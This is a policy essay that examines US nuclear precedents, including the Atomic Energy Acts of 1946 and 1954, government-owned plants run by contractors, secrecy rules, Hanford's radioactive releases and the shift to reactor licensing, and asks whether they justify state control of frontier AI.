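# Precedents for placing catastrophic technologies under state rather than private control

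## What it means for a state to control a dangerous technology

Governments have dealt in very different ways with technologies that could kill large numbers of people. In 1947 no American company could own plutonium, one of the two materials used to fuel the first atomic bombs, because the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) gave all title to it and similar materials to a new federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. In 2026 private firms own the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier AI. Even talk of public ownership starts from this private ownership. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was floating a public stake of only five per cent in the leading firms.

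Some writers want the state to take over far more than that, and they often argue that governments can take charge of AI because they once took charge of atomic energy. Judging such an argument from precedent requires knowing what "control" consisted of in the earlier case, and it usually involved more than one thing.

### The forms of control

The 1946 Act separated title (legal ownership) from custody (physical possession). No private person could own fissionable material, the Act's term for plutonium, enriched uranium and similar materials, but the Commission could let a research laboratory or hospital hold amounts too small for a bomb. It had to recall the material from any holder who ignored the safety rules.

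Operation is the daily running of a plant or laboratory, which the state may contract out to a company or university. Authority to use is the right to decide to fire a weapon, and whoever holds the weapon need not have that right. Under President Truman, the civilian Commission kept almost the whole stockpile because of fears that the military might use it too soon, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the armed forces had custody of nearly every weapon but could not use one without the President's authority, given directly or delegated. The 1946 Act contains no rule on the use of the bomb.

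Licensing leaves ownership or operation in private hands but requires a permit, which the state can revoke or make subject to conditions and inspections. The U.S. Congress chose this lighter form of control for mined uranium. A company could own the metal but needed a licence to sell or ship more than trivial quantities. The state can revoke a licence by whatever procedure it has laid down, but it has to pay to take title to private property, so Congress promised just compensation to anyone who already owned fissionable material.

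A state that controls information about a technology restricts even people who own none of the materials or equipment. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Such data were restricted regardless of who had written them, and stayed secret unless the Atomic Energy Commission released them. Anyone who passed them on with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if a jury recommended it.

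The last form of control is the allocation of losses, meaning the rules on who pays after an accident. An indemnity is a promise, by the state or another party, to pay damages for which an operator is liable. A liability cap is a legal limit on the total damages payable for one accident. The current Atomic Energy Act, as published by govinfo, allows the United States both to fund part of the public's losses from a nuclear incident and to limit what the liable parties owe. Its stated purposes are to protect the public and to encourage the industry, so this form of control can benefit those it controls.

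A state monopoly exists when only the state may own a material or facility, even if contractors do all the work. Nationalization is the transfer of a private firm or its assets to state ownership, so a five per cent state shareholding does not qualify.

### A state plant under private management

The plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, combined several of these forms. In late 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Army's bomb project, persuaded the chemical company DuPont to design, build and run it. According to *DuPont Company*, a short official history from the Department of Energy, the company took its costs plus a fee of one dollar, because its leaders feared renewed accusations of war profiteering. The government got any patents and in return indemnified DuPont against losses and liabilities. DuPont also insisted on complete control of the work, which Groves happily granted.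 The state thus owned the property and bore the financial risk, while DuPont made the daily decisions but had no say in whether a bomb would be used.

When the war ended, DuPont wanted to stop running the reactors. The Secretary of War pleaded with its president, who declined to continue. The government owned the reactors but could not make the company run them, so Groves turned to General Electric. According to the Department of Energy, the new contract also gave General Electric a government-owned laboratory to build and run near its home plant in Schenectady, New York, where it could pursue atomic power. Physics Today's *Plutonium Production* (1951) reports that General Electric's contract was extended to the middle of 1956.

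Congress deliberately kept contractors running nuclear facilities. The Department of Energy's *Discussion of the Origin, Characteristics, and Significance* (2007), a guide to these contracts, reproduces a Senate committee's 1946 explanation that it wanted the state alone to produce fissionable material while leaving room for the country's habit of relying on private business. The federal government also relied on contractors because it had lacked the necessary physics expertise and manufacturing skill during the war. By the 1960s, according to *Economy in Government Contracting*, DuPont ran the plutonium plant at Savannah River, Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran both weapons laboratories.

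In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how private such an operator remains. It examined three contracts for work at atomic laboratories, which it described as typical in most respects. The government took title to the contractors' purchases directly from the sellers, bore the risk of loss and supplied the money in advance. But the contractors hired and supervised their own staff and placed orders in their own names, and the government disclaimed responsibility for their employees' wrongs. The Court held unanimously that the contractors, although they worked inside a state monopoly, were distinct enough from the government for New Mexico to tax them.

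### What there is to control

Fissionable material consists of atoms whose nuclei split when struck by a neutron, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Little of it occurs naturally. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so a plant has to separate the atoms by a minute difference in weight. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Reactors make it by exposing uranium to neutrons, and workers then have to extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* (1943) gives the plant's expected output as about one pound of plutonium a day. To achieve this, DuPont and the Army undertook what the Department of Energy describes as the largest single construction project of the war, with a camp for up to 51,000 people. Even then, production was fragile.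 By early 1946, sustained operation had swollen the graphite cores of all three reactors and distorted the tubes that held the uranium and cooling water. The Army put one reactor on standby and reduced the power of the other two.

A pathogen stock is a laboratory's supply of a disease-causing microbe, usually kept in small frozen or freeze-dried vials. A laboratory can grow more from a single vial, so an inspector learns less from counting vials than from weighing plutonium. Laboratory stocks matter more when the microbe is no longer found in nature. Variola virus, which causes smallpox, no longer circulates among people and has no animal host, whereas anthrax bacteria also live in soil, where a state cannot secure them.

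An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on a large body of data, measures its errors, adjusts the weights to reduce those errors, and repeats the process many times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and for frontier models developers need data centres full of specialised chips. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training did. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer lets anyone download.

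### The argument from precedent

Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. An earlier hazard, such as plutonium, had certain features.
2. Those features justified a particular arrangement for controlling it.
3. Frontier AI has the same features.
4. So a like arrangement would be justified for frontier AI.

Advocates seldom spell all of this out. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, a label that stands in for several premises. Opponents object to this looseness. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that every major technological revolution brings the same demand for central management of a powerful technology. He has a point when power is the only shared feature advocates cite, since their argument would then apply just as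 well to the telephone. The argument needs shared features that most technologies lack.

The second premise combines a historical claim, that lawmakers acted because of those features, with a judgement that they were right to. The argument can therefore fail before it is applied to AI, for example if the features were not the real reason. A legislature might create a monopoly because the state already owned everything, or to settle a quarrel between departments, and cite the danger because it sounds like a better reason. An advocate can reply that a good reason stays good even if nobody acted on it at the time. That seems correct, but it changes the argument, because the case then rests on the features alone and is no longer supported by the fact that an earlier Congress did something similar.

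A state monopoly on a dangerous technology can fail through accidents and leaks, or by blocking useful work for decades even if no accident occurs. Its performance is hard to judge, because a clean record may owe as much to luck as to the rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's warning that history offers no direct counterfactuals. It also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who add that the nuclear age is a sample of one.

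The remaining possibility is that AI lacks these features. Critics of nuclear-inspired proposals often argue that the two domains differ too much for the comparison to help. Hatz answers that much of the literature does not depend on close similarity. Scholars borrow concepts such as deterrence from nuclear history, look for mistakes to avoid, or cite its bolder schemes to make radical ideas easier to discuss. These uses are legitimate, but they do not establish that a state should own anything. Copying a nuclear arrangement for AI is justified only if AI shares the particular features that justified the original.

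### Six features to test

Six features are candidates for that justifying role.

- A chokepoint is a scarce input or facility without which nobody can produce the hazard, so that controlling it controls the hazard.
- Difficulty of reproduction is the time, money and skill that an outsider would need to make the hazard afresh or to multiply it from a sample.
- Losses exceed private insurance when the worst plausible accident would cost more than the operator could pay and more than insurers would agree to cover.
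- Military value is the advantage that a technology gives to armed forces, and that a state therefore wants to have and to deny to its rivals.
- Existing state ownership means that the government already owns most of the material, plant and know-how when it writes the rules, and so has little to take from anyone.
- Small civilian value forgone means that society gives up few peaceful benefits, as far as people can tell at the time, by keeping private parties out.

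These features do not all support the same form of control. Losses too large to insure give the state a reason to share the cost or demand safer operation, but not, by themselves, a reason to own the plant. Military value bears most directly on secrecy and on who may authorize use. A chokepoint makes control feasible, though not necessarily desirable, and affects where the state should apply it. In 1946 the U.S. Congress required government ownership of fissionable material, which was scarce and hard to produce, but only required licenses for dealings in mined uranium. Most of the features also vary in degree. Congress exempted from state ownership any research facility that the Commission judged too small to produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time, so officials had to decide where the state monopoly began.

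## 1945 to 1953: Congress makes fissionable material state property

When the Second World War ended, the United States government already owned nearly everything needed to make an atomic bomb. In a message to Congress on 3 October 1945, President Truman noted that the war had given the country two vast plants, in Washington State and Tennessee, and an organisation of scientists, engineers and skilled workers to run them (Truman Library, 1945). He warned that many of these people were preparing to leave, largely because they did not know what national policy would be. He asked for a commission to take charge of the plants and control every source of atomic energy in the country. Congress therefore had to decide who would permanently run a large public enterprise, and hardly any private firm stood to lose a plant.

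### Soldiers or civilians

Truman first backed a bill that came out of the War Department. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Kenneth Royall, a War Department official, and William Marbury, a private lawyer, drafted it with a committee that the Secretary of War had set up to advise on the bomb. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it. The bill would have created a commission with sole custody of all raw materials, plants and technical information connected with fissionable material. Military officers could have served on the commission alongside civilians, and in some circumstances the President could have appointed officers to its two powerful full-time posts. Anyone who broke the bill's secrecy rules would have faced up to ten years in prison according to *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021), or up to five according to the museum.

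May at first allowed one day of hearings. General Groves testified with Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of the country's wartime science, that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Many scientists who had worked on the bomb objected that the bill would keep research under military control in peacetime. They lobbied Congress and won a second day, when the physicists Leo Szilard and Herbert Anderson said that such a severe law would keep young scientists out of the field. Petitioners from Chicago and Oak Ridge warned that security rules could prevent outsiders from learning of decisions they might want to criticise, which would leave the commission almost immune from review.

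The full House never voted on the bill, although the museum writes that it passed there easily. Time's *THE ATOMIC AGE*, a report from those weeks, describes a House committee overhauling it amid many protests. Truman withdrew his support. On 20 December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a special committee on atomic energy, introduced a replacement bill with a civilian commission. Groves thought its security provisions weak and objected to civilians having custody of the bombs, according to Atomic Archive. The senators partly accommodated him by adding a Military Liaison Committee. It could appeal against the commissioners' decisions to the Secretaries of War and the Navy and, if either agreed, to the President.

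The Senate passed McMahon's bill by voice vote on 1 June 1946, after little more than two hours, according to Time. The House wanted one military member on the commission, but Time reported that it backed down when the two chambers met to settle their differences. Truman signed the Act on 1 August.

Nearly all of this argument concerned who inside the state should be in charge. Time's *THE CONGRESS* reported that the question for senators was mainly whether civilians or the military should guard the secret. McMahon's earlier bill, introduced within a month of Japan's surrender, already banned private exploitation, according to the Evening Post's *USE OF ATOMIC ENERGY* (1945). Time did find some scientists who objected to the monopoly itself. They thought that nationalizing atomic research would be a fatal error, and talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. But they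 were worried about research, and were not asking for companies to own plutonium.

### The reasons given for a monopoly

Truman supported a government monopoly on fissionable material mainly for safety. In his *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control* (1946), he conceded that a monopoly had disadvantages but called them small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own or produce substances that affected the safety of the entire nation.

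Secrecy was a weaker reason than the senators thought. Scientists told them that there was no secret to guard, and Truman had told Congress that scientists agreed almost unanimously that the essential theory was already widely known. Manufacturing methods were less widely known, and secrecy could still delay other countries, though not by much. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, estimated the effect of releasing enough information for other governments to judge a plan of international control. The release might save a well-equipped country as much as one of the five years it would otherwise need to build atomic weapons.

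The public had also paid for the development of atomic energy, an argument that carried the most weight in the dispute over patents. The American Bar Association and the National Association of Manufacturers opposed the Senate's patent restrictions, which some critics called socialistic. Senator Eugene Millikin, a Colorado Republican, defended the restrictions for ninety minutes before the conference committee. *A Law Is Passed* (1948), by Byron Miller, who helped write the law, records Millikin's conclusion that only the Senate version would serve the public interest in a field developed entirely at taxpayers' expense. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog that quotes the passage, suggests he may have had another motive, because he had once been president of an oil company. The blog infers this from his career and cites no statement or document in which he connects his oil background to his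 position on patents.

Truman also worried about private profit, mainly in the form of monopoly. In his 1945 message he asked for licences on terms that would spread the peacetime products widely and prevent any firm from monopolising them. In the 1946 letter he wanted private companies to develop devices that used atomic energy, with compulsory patent licensing and regulated royalties. So he did not object to firms making money from atomic energy as long as they did not own the fissionable material.

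It is hard to tell how much of the monopoly was due to the danger and how much to the government's already having nearly everything. Congress let private owners keep their uranium ore, which fits either explanation, because they already held the ore and it was much less dangerous than plutonium. The stronger evidence is that Congress revoked existing private patents on the production of fissionable material and claimed any such material that private researchers might later make with their own money. It would have needed neither rule if it had only wanted to keep what the government had. Existing ownership made the monopoly cheap and easy to pass, but Congress was also willing to take private property.

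Congress and Truman both presented the arrangement as provisional. In the Act's opening section, Congress declared that the civilian effects of atomic energy could not yet be determined and that any legislation would need revision. In July 1948, Truman said public ownership had to continue until people understood the technology better and had devised safeguards against its hazards (Truman Library, 1948). The case for the monopoly therefore rested partly on ignorance about atomic energy, and would weaken as people learned more. None of these documents mentions the cost of an accident or the difficulty of insuring against one.

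### What the Act took and what it left

Section 4 made the Atomic Energy Commission the exclusive owner of production facilities, except those exempted for research. The definition covered important components as well as whole plants. Outside research, a firm needed a licence even to manufacture such equipment. Wilful violation carried up to five years in prison, and a jury could recommend death if the offender meant to injure the United States.

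Under section 5, the Commission's title extended to any fissionable material produced later and to any other substance the Commission later classed as fissionable. A former owner who thought the compensation too low could take half of it at once and sue for the rest. Americans could not import or export the material, or take part, even indirectly, in producing it abroad.

Section 7 appeared to allow private industry to enter the field. When the Commission judged that some civilian use had become practical, it had to report to the President on the likely social, political, economic and international effects. The President then sent the report to Congress. Once Congress had been in session for ninety days, the Commission could issue licences unless Congress had forbidden them. The licences ran for a fixed term, the Commission could revoke them, and holders had to share technical information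 so that others could enter the field. The Commission also had to refuse or restrict any licence that might foster a private monopoly.

The same section removed most of this opportunity by barring licences for any activity that produced fissionable material along the way, except under the rules for research and for the Commission's own plants. A reactor that runs on ordinary uranium makes plutonium as it operates, so a company could not have obtained a licence for such a power station, however favourable the report to Congress. Private utilities could at most buy surplus energy from the Commission's production plants, under contracts that had to keep resale prices reasonable.

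Section 10 governed restricted data, and its penalties applied to anyone who held the information, lawfully or not. A person who passed it on with reason to believe it would be used to injure the country or help a foreign nation could go to prison for ten years, even without intending harm. Before the Commission could give a contractor's employee access, the Federal Bureau of Investigation had to investigate that person's character, associations and loyalty. Congress also barred any exchange of information on industrial uses with other countries until it had declared that effective international safeguards existed. Section 16 let the Commission ask a court to stop someone who was about to break the Act, so it could try to prevent a publication as well as punish one.

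Section 11 applied the division between weapons and peaceful uses to patents. Nobody could patent an invention useful solely for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons. Inventors had to report such discoveries to the Commission, usually within sixty days, and could apply for an award. Patents on peaceful applications were still allowed, but the Commission could declare one "affected with the public interest", after which it and its licensees could use the invention for a reasonable royalty.

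### A bomb's worth as the dividing line

A complete ban on private possession would have stopped much university physics and some medical research. Congress therefore used the amount of material needed for a bomb as the limit on what an exempt research facility could make within a reasonable period and on what the Commission could distribute to any applicant.

A hospital could apply directly for fissionable material to treat patients, because medical therapy needed no licence under section 7. The hospital would have had custody of the material but not title to it, and would have had to return it if it used it for a purpose other than the one it had described. Most hospitals instead wanted the radioactive by-products of reactors, such as radioactive iodine, which cannot fuel a bomb. Congress did not reserve title to these by-products, and the Commission could sell them or give them away, with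 preference for medicine and research.

A university could own a reactor if the reactor was small enough. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms. A 100-kilowatt research reactor would make a tenth of a gram a day and need more than 160 years to accumulate that much. Hanford, at its expected output of a pound a day, needed about two weeks. The university would not own the plutonium that formed in its fuel, but it would receive compensation for it if the research was privately financed. The Commission had to require regular reports and make frequent inspections. North Carolina State College opened the first university-owned reactor in 1953, while these rules were still in force.

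The exemption covered only facilities useful for research and development, so a company could not lawfully build a commercial plutonium plant of its own, whatever the size. It could run a plant for the Commission under contract, but it could not own the plant or the plutonium produced there.

Cases in between were harder. A ten-megawatt reactor would need about 600 days to make six kilograms, and Congress did not specify whether that was a reasonable period. It also did not specify the quantity in a bomb, which was secret and which better designs could reduce. Thresholds for training compute raise the same difficulty. Several applicants might also have pooled their permissible amounts, but Congress guarded against this by prohibiting transfers of fissionable material without the Commission's authority and by letting the Commission refuse any applicant on grounds of national security.

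### Why inspection alone might fail

Congress could have left the plants in private hands and sent in inspectors. The fullest argument against relying on inspection came from a separate debate over how to stop other countries from building bombs. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own and operate all the dangerous parts of the industry. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. David Lilienthal led the board that wrote it and later became the Commission's first chairman. Three of the board's five members were executives at New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric, so hostility to private business probably doesn't explain their conclusion.

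*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, started from the hope that inspection would work but abandoned that hope because of the facts. The underlying problem was that peaceful and military work shared most of the same steps. If countries could run plutonium reactors for power and had only promised not to make bombs, an inspector would have to judge what they intended to do with the plutonium. Each country would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to cheat.

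Inspection on the necessary scale also looked impractical. In the text at Atomic Archive, the board cites an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and perhaps even students were working. Able scientists would not want to do this dreary work. Without them, the inspectors would fall behind, because people can't search intelligently for a device if they have never heard of the principle behind it.

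The board expected public ownership to solve these problems together. In a chapter also at Atomic Archive, it reasoned that if only the international authority could lawfully mine uranium or run a plutonium reactor, any other such mine or reactor would itself be a warning, and nobody would have to prove what its owner intended. Because the authority would also do research and run plants, it could attract good scientists and would be among the first to learn of new methods.

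The plan faced serious objections. The board conceded that any plan of international control would probably speed up the loss of the American monopoly, since the United States would have to hand over knowledge and eventually plants (reproduced by Atomic Archive). A government could also seize the authority's plants on its territory. The board replied that a seizure would be an unmistakable danger signal, but the signal would offer protection only if other countries acted on it. The Secretary of State published the report as a basis for discussion, not as policy. By October 1948, according to a speech by Truman (Truman Library, 1948), the great majority of countries on the United Nations commission had agreed to an international agency with powers of ownership and management. The Soviet Union had refused, and the plan went no further.

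The Acheson-Lilienthal report is a weaker argument for a state monopoly at home than it first appears. It called national rivalry the heart of the difficulty, and a government does not face that difficulty in the same form with its own companies, because it can send the police. A government can also make unlicensed possession a crime without owning anything, and a violation would then give the same warning as an unauthorised mine under the report's plan. The report's point about knowledge applies better at home, since a regulator that runs no plants may well understand them less than the firms it inspects. But that supports giving the state its own laboratories, not necessarily banning everyone else's. The report also cannot have prompted the American monopoly, because McMahon had introduced his bill three months before the report appeared.

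### The monopoly at work

From January 1947 the Commission owned the plants, while companies and universities ran most of them. Section 4 required contractors to submit to frequent inspection, follow the Commission's safety and security rules, and obtain permission before subcontracting any of the work. The Commission could award a contract without competitive bidding if it certified that national security required this. Firms could still withdraw, as DuPont had from Hanford. Monsanto gave up the Clinton laboratory at Oak Ridge in 1947, and Union Carbide took its place. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the Commission's official history, covers this change.

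The arrangement worked for its military purpose. The Commission built up the stockpile and in November 1952 exploded the first thermonuclear device, in which a fission bomb sets off the fusion of hydrogen. It was less successful at keeping secrets, though the worst failure came before the Commission existed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union while the Army was in charge, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. State ownership of all American plutonium did not prevent this, because the Soviet Union needed only the information and made its own material.

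Civilian power advanced slowly, which Atomic Insights blames on the patent rules and the secrecy. From 1951 several groups of companies, one of them formed by Dow Chemical and Detroit Edison, studied reactor designs at their own expense, so Atomic Insights makes too strong a claim when it says that no commercial enterprise invested in useful atomic energy until Congress changed the law in 1954. But the companies could not build what they designed, and the Commission gave weapons priority over power. As Time's *THE ATOM* reported, the Commission eventually announced that it would ask Congress to let private companies build and operate reactors. Truman's judgement that a monopoly had only small disadvantages may have been fair in 1946, when nobody had a working power reactor, but it became less so as engineers learned how to build one.

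### Releases, fallout and human experiments

On the night of 2 December 1949, workers at Hanford deliberately released radioactive gas over eastern Washington. The operation, later known as the Green Run, was meant to help the Air Force learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from a distance. Hanford normally left spent fuel to cool for about three months, so that its short-lived radioactivity could decay before workers dissolved the fuel to extract plutonium. This time they waited about sixteen days. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed in 1994, put the release at roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131. A curie is 37 billion atomic decays a second. Iodine-131 falls on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in the human thyroid gland, where it can cause cancer.

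People living downwind learned of the Green Run only in 1986, when the Department of Energy released thousands of pages of Hanford's records under public pressure. Those records also showed that the experiment accounted for only a small part of Hanford's emissions. A federally funded reconstruction estimated that ordinary plutonium production there released about 685,000 curies of iodine-131 from 1944 through 1947, more than eighty times as much as the Green Run. Much of this was released because the Army, and later the Commission, wanted plutonium quickly and processed fuel that had not cooled for long. The health effects are less clear. A large study completed in 2002 found no link between estimated doses and thyroid disease among people who had been children near Hanford.

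In January 1951 the Commission began to explode bombs in the open air in Nevada. The National Cancer Institute estimated in 1997 that the Nevada tests had released about 150 million curies of iodine-131. The average American received a thyroid dose of about two rads (a unit of the radiation energy that tissue absorbs), and young children received roughly three to seven times as much. The institute's researchers calculated that this exposure might eventually cause between 11,300 and 212,000 additional cases of thyroid cancer. The Commission had arranged to warn makers of photographic film about coming fallout, which spoiled their products, but gave no comparable warning to people whose children drank contaminated milk.

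Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb project and then for the Commission also injected plutonium into eighteen patients at hospitals in Oak Ridge, Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco to study what it does in the body. The Advisory Committee found that, with one possible exception, the patients did not know what they were receiving. It also found that most of the thousands of other government-sponsored radiation experiments over three decades used small tracer doses unlikely to have caused physical harm. In April 1947 a Commission official instructed staff at Oak Ridge to classify as secret any document on human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

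### Secrecy or state ownership

That instruction is the clearest evidence that secrecy did damage, because the official's stated reasons had nothing to do with enemies. Secrecy rules that Congress had written to keep bomb designs from other countries also protected the Commission from American citizens, as the scientists' petition of 1945 had warned. Congress kept some oversight. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1947) told Congress that it could not present important parts of its programme in a public report, and instead discussed them with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, eighteen legislators whom the Act entitled to full information. But the committee met behind closed doors, and the people downwind of Hanford could not question it about a release they had never heard of.

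Secrecy does not explain everything. The Nevada tests were public knowledge, and people in nearby towns could see the flashes, but they had no independent judge of the risk. The Commission built the bombs, tested them and told the public that the tests were safe. Under the Act, it also set the safety standards for its own plants, and the definition of the "persons" bound by the Act's prohibitions excluded it.

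Residents downwind of the Nevada site won a judgment in 1984, but an appeal court overturned it three years later because federal law protects the government from suits over such policy decisions. A private company could not have used that defence in its own right. State ownership therefore mattered largely because the owner was also the regulator and was difficult to sue.

Private firms might have behaved no better. General Electric ran Hanford during the Green Run, and in the 1920s the U.S. Radium Corporation, which had no state secrets to keep, suppressed an expert report on the radium paint that was poisoning its workers. A Harvard physiologist published the radium findings in 1925 despite the company's objections, and five of the workers obtained a settlement in 1928, whereas the Green Run stayed secret for thirty-six years. Statutory secrecy seems to best explain that delay. The radioactive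 releases themselves had more to do with military urgency and the lack of any outside body that could block them.

### The Progressive case

The most direct test of statutory secrecy came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The 1954 Act had opened reactors to private firms, but Congress had kept the category of restricted data and the power to seek court orders against disclosure. Morland had no security clearance and had assembled his account from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that his sources made no difference, because data on weapon design are restricted from the moment anyone conceives them, even if that person worked from public sources.

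In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the article. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case partly because Congress had specifically authorised injunctions to protect restricted data. He doubted that the article would enable anyone to build a bomb at home, but thought that it might help a country develop one faster. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would curtail its freedom to publish, while wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war.

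The order lasted about six months. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a researcher found that Los Alamos had mistakenly put detailed reports on thermonuclear weapons on the open shelves of its public library. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, described much of the same information in a letter to a senator, which a Madison newspaper printed on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. No appeal court ruled on whether Congress may make a citizen's own deductions secret. The government had lost control of the information, but anyone who wanted to use it would still have needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

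## 1954 to 2026: private reactors under federal licence

By 1954 the United States had lost its monopoly on atomic weapons. Britain had tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and both were building reactors to generate electricity. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes Congress's decision to allow private reactors mainly to this rivalry. Forecasters saw no urgent need for atomic power stations, but officials feared that the United States would lose prestige if another country built them first. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that countries short of power would gradually side with the Soviets if they were first to develop atomic power.

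Private ownership also had domestic political support. Republicans on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had long favoured it and began drafting amendments in 1950, according to Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's *Atomic Energy Acts*. President Eisenhower's election gave them an ally in the White House. Democrats who wanted only the government to run nuclear power stations held the Senate floor for nearly two weeks in July 1954, but they lost, and Eisenhower signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* in August.

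### Which reasons for the monopoly had lapsed

Secrecy was largely no longer a reason to keep reactors under government control, since the countries that worried Congress most were already building them. Companies had also told the Joint Committee in 1953 that they could make no progress without reactor data. Congress gave them access to the data but kept weapon designs secret.

By 1954, engineers had resolved only some of the ignorance about atomic energy that Congress had admitted in 1946. Government test reactors had produced electricity, and Congress now declared that atomic energy could serve peaceful purposes. But engineers still did not know how years of radiation would affect the metal in a reactor, or how to protect people after a large accident. In 1956 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside safety experts told the Joint Committee that deciding whether the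 hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

The danger Truman had stressed remained. Plutonium was as useful for bombs as before, and the bombs had become far more destructive. The argument that taxpayers had paid for the technology had, if anything, grown stronger after eight more years of public spending. Congress overrode both concerns because it now saw more value in civilian reactors and thought licences could contain the risk. So the 1954 Act is poor evidence that a state monopoly ends when the danger fades. It fits better with the view that legislators give up a monopoly when they come to think that keeping it would sacrifice too many benefits.

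### What moved to private firms

Congress transferred ownership in stages and never transferred the weapons.

| | From 1946 | From 1954 | From 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | State monopoly | Private ownership under licence | Private ownership under licence |
| Title to reactor fuel | State | State, which lent the fuel to firms | Firms could own it, and from mid-1973 had to |
| Enrichment plants | State | State | State, until the 1990s |
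| Nuclear weapons | State | State | State |

Firms entered the field slowly. By August 1955 five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants, and two of them wanted no government help. The Commission offered the others free research in its laboratories and waived its fuel-loan charges for seven years. But utilities expected nuclear power to cost more than coal, and they worried about accidents that no insurer would fully cover. Congress addressed the insurance problem in 1957 by promising public money. Democrats impatient with the pace had proposed in 1956 that the Commission build six pilot plants itself, but Congress narrowly rejected the idea. By 1962 six sizeable power reactors were running.

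The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* of 1964 ended compulsory state title to the fuel. "Special nuclear material" was the 1954 Act's term for fissionable material. A utility could now buy uranium and pay the Commission to enrich it in a state plant. Utilities had had custody of their fuel since their first reactors started, and the Commission's rules on guarding and counting it applied whoever held title. The 1964 Act therefore mostly transferred to utilities the cost of the fuel and the right to sell the plutonium that formed in it. State title had done little for safety that licences could not do.

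### How a reactor licence works

A company first applies for a construction permit, describing the site, design and safety features for the regulator's staff to review. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, gives a separate opinion, and objectors can ask for a hearing. In the early decades the Commission could grant a permit before the design was finished, leaving unresolved questions for later, if it had "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant without undue risk to the public.

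Once the plant is complete, the company needs an operating licence before it can load fuel. By then the regulator knows the most about the plant but is under the most pressure to approve it, because the owner has spent its money and pays interest for every month of delay. Since 1989 companies have had the option of applying for a combined licence before they start building, so most of the argument happens before construction. An operating licence lasts up to forty years, and the regulator can renew it for twenty at a time.

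Inspectors then watch the plant as it runs, and since 1979 at least two have worked permanently at each site. The regulator can fine an owner or issue a formal order. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, counts 71 serious enforcement actions taken in 2025 against licence holders and others. An owner must apply for an amendment to change anything fixed in the licence, such as the maximum power.

The regulator can also order a shutdown, which stops a reactor within hours. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. But a closed reactor still contains intensely radioactive fuel, which stays in private custody for decades. The owner has to guard that fuel and dismantle the plant, and keeps its licence until the regulator judges the site clean.

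### What the regulator has to measure

Licensing works only if the regulator can tell a safe plant from a dangerous one. Radiation leaving the plant is the easiest thing to measure. The Commission set a yearly dose limit of 0.5 rem (a unit of biological damage from radiation) for a hypothetical person standing at the plant boundary all year. In 1968 most plants released less than 3 per cent of the radioactivity this rule allowed in liquids and less than 1 per cent of what it allowed in gases.

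Nuclear fuel is hard to keep track of. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission found that a private company at Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs. Some officials suspected theft on behalf of Israel, but investigators never proved it, and much of the uranium may have ended up in the plant's pipes, floors and waste. The federal government still owned the uranium, so the company had to pay for the loss, but government ownership did not help anyone find the missing material.

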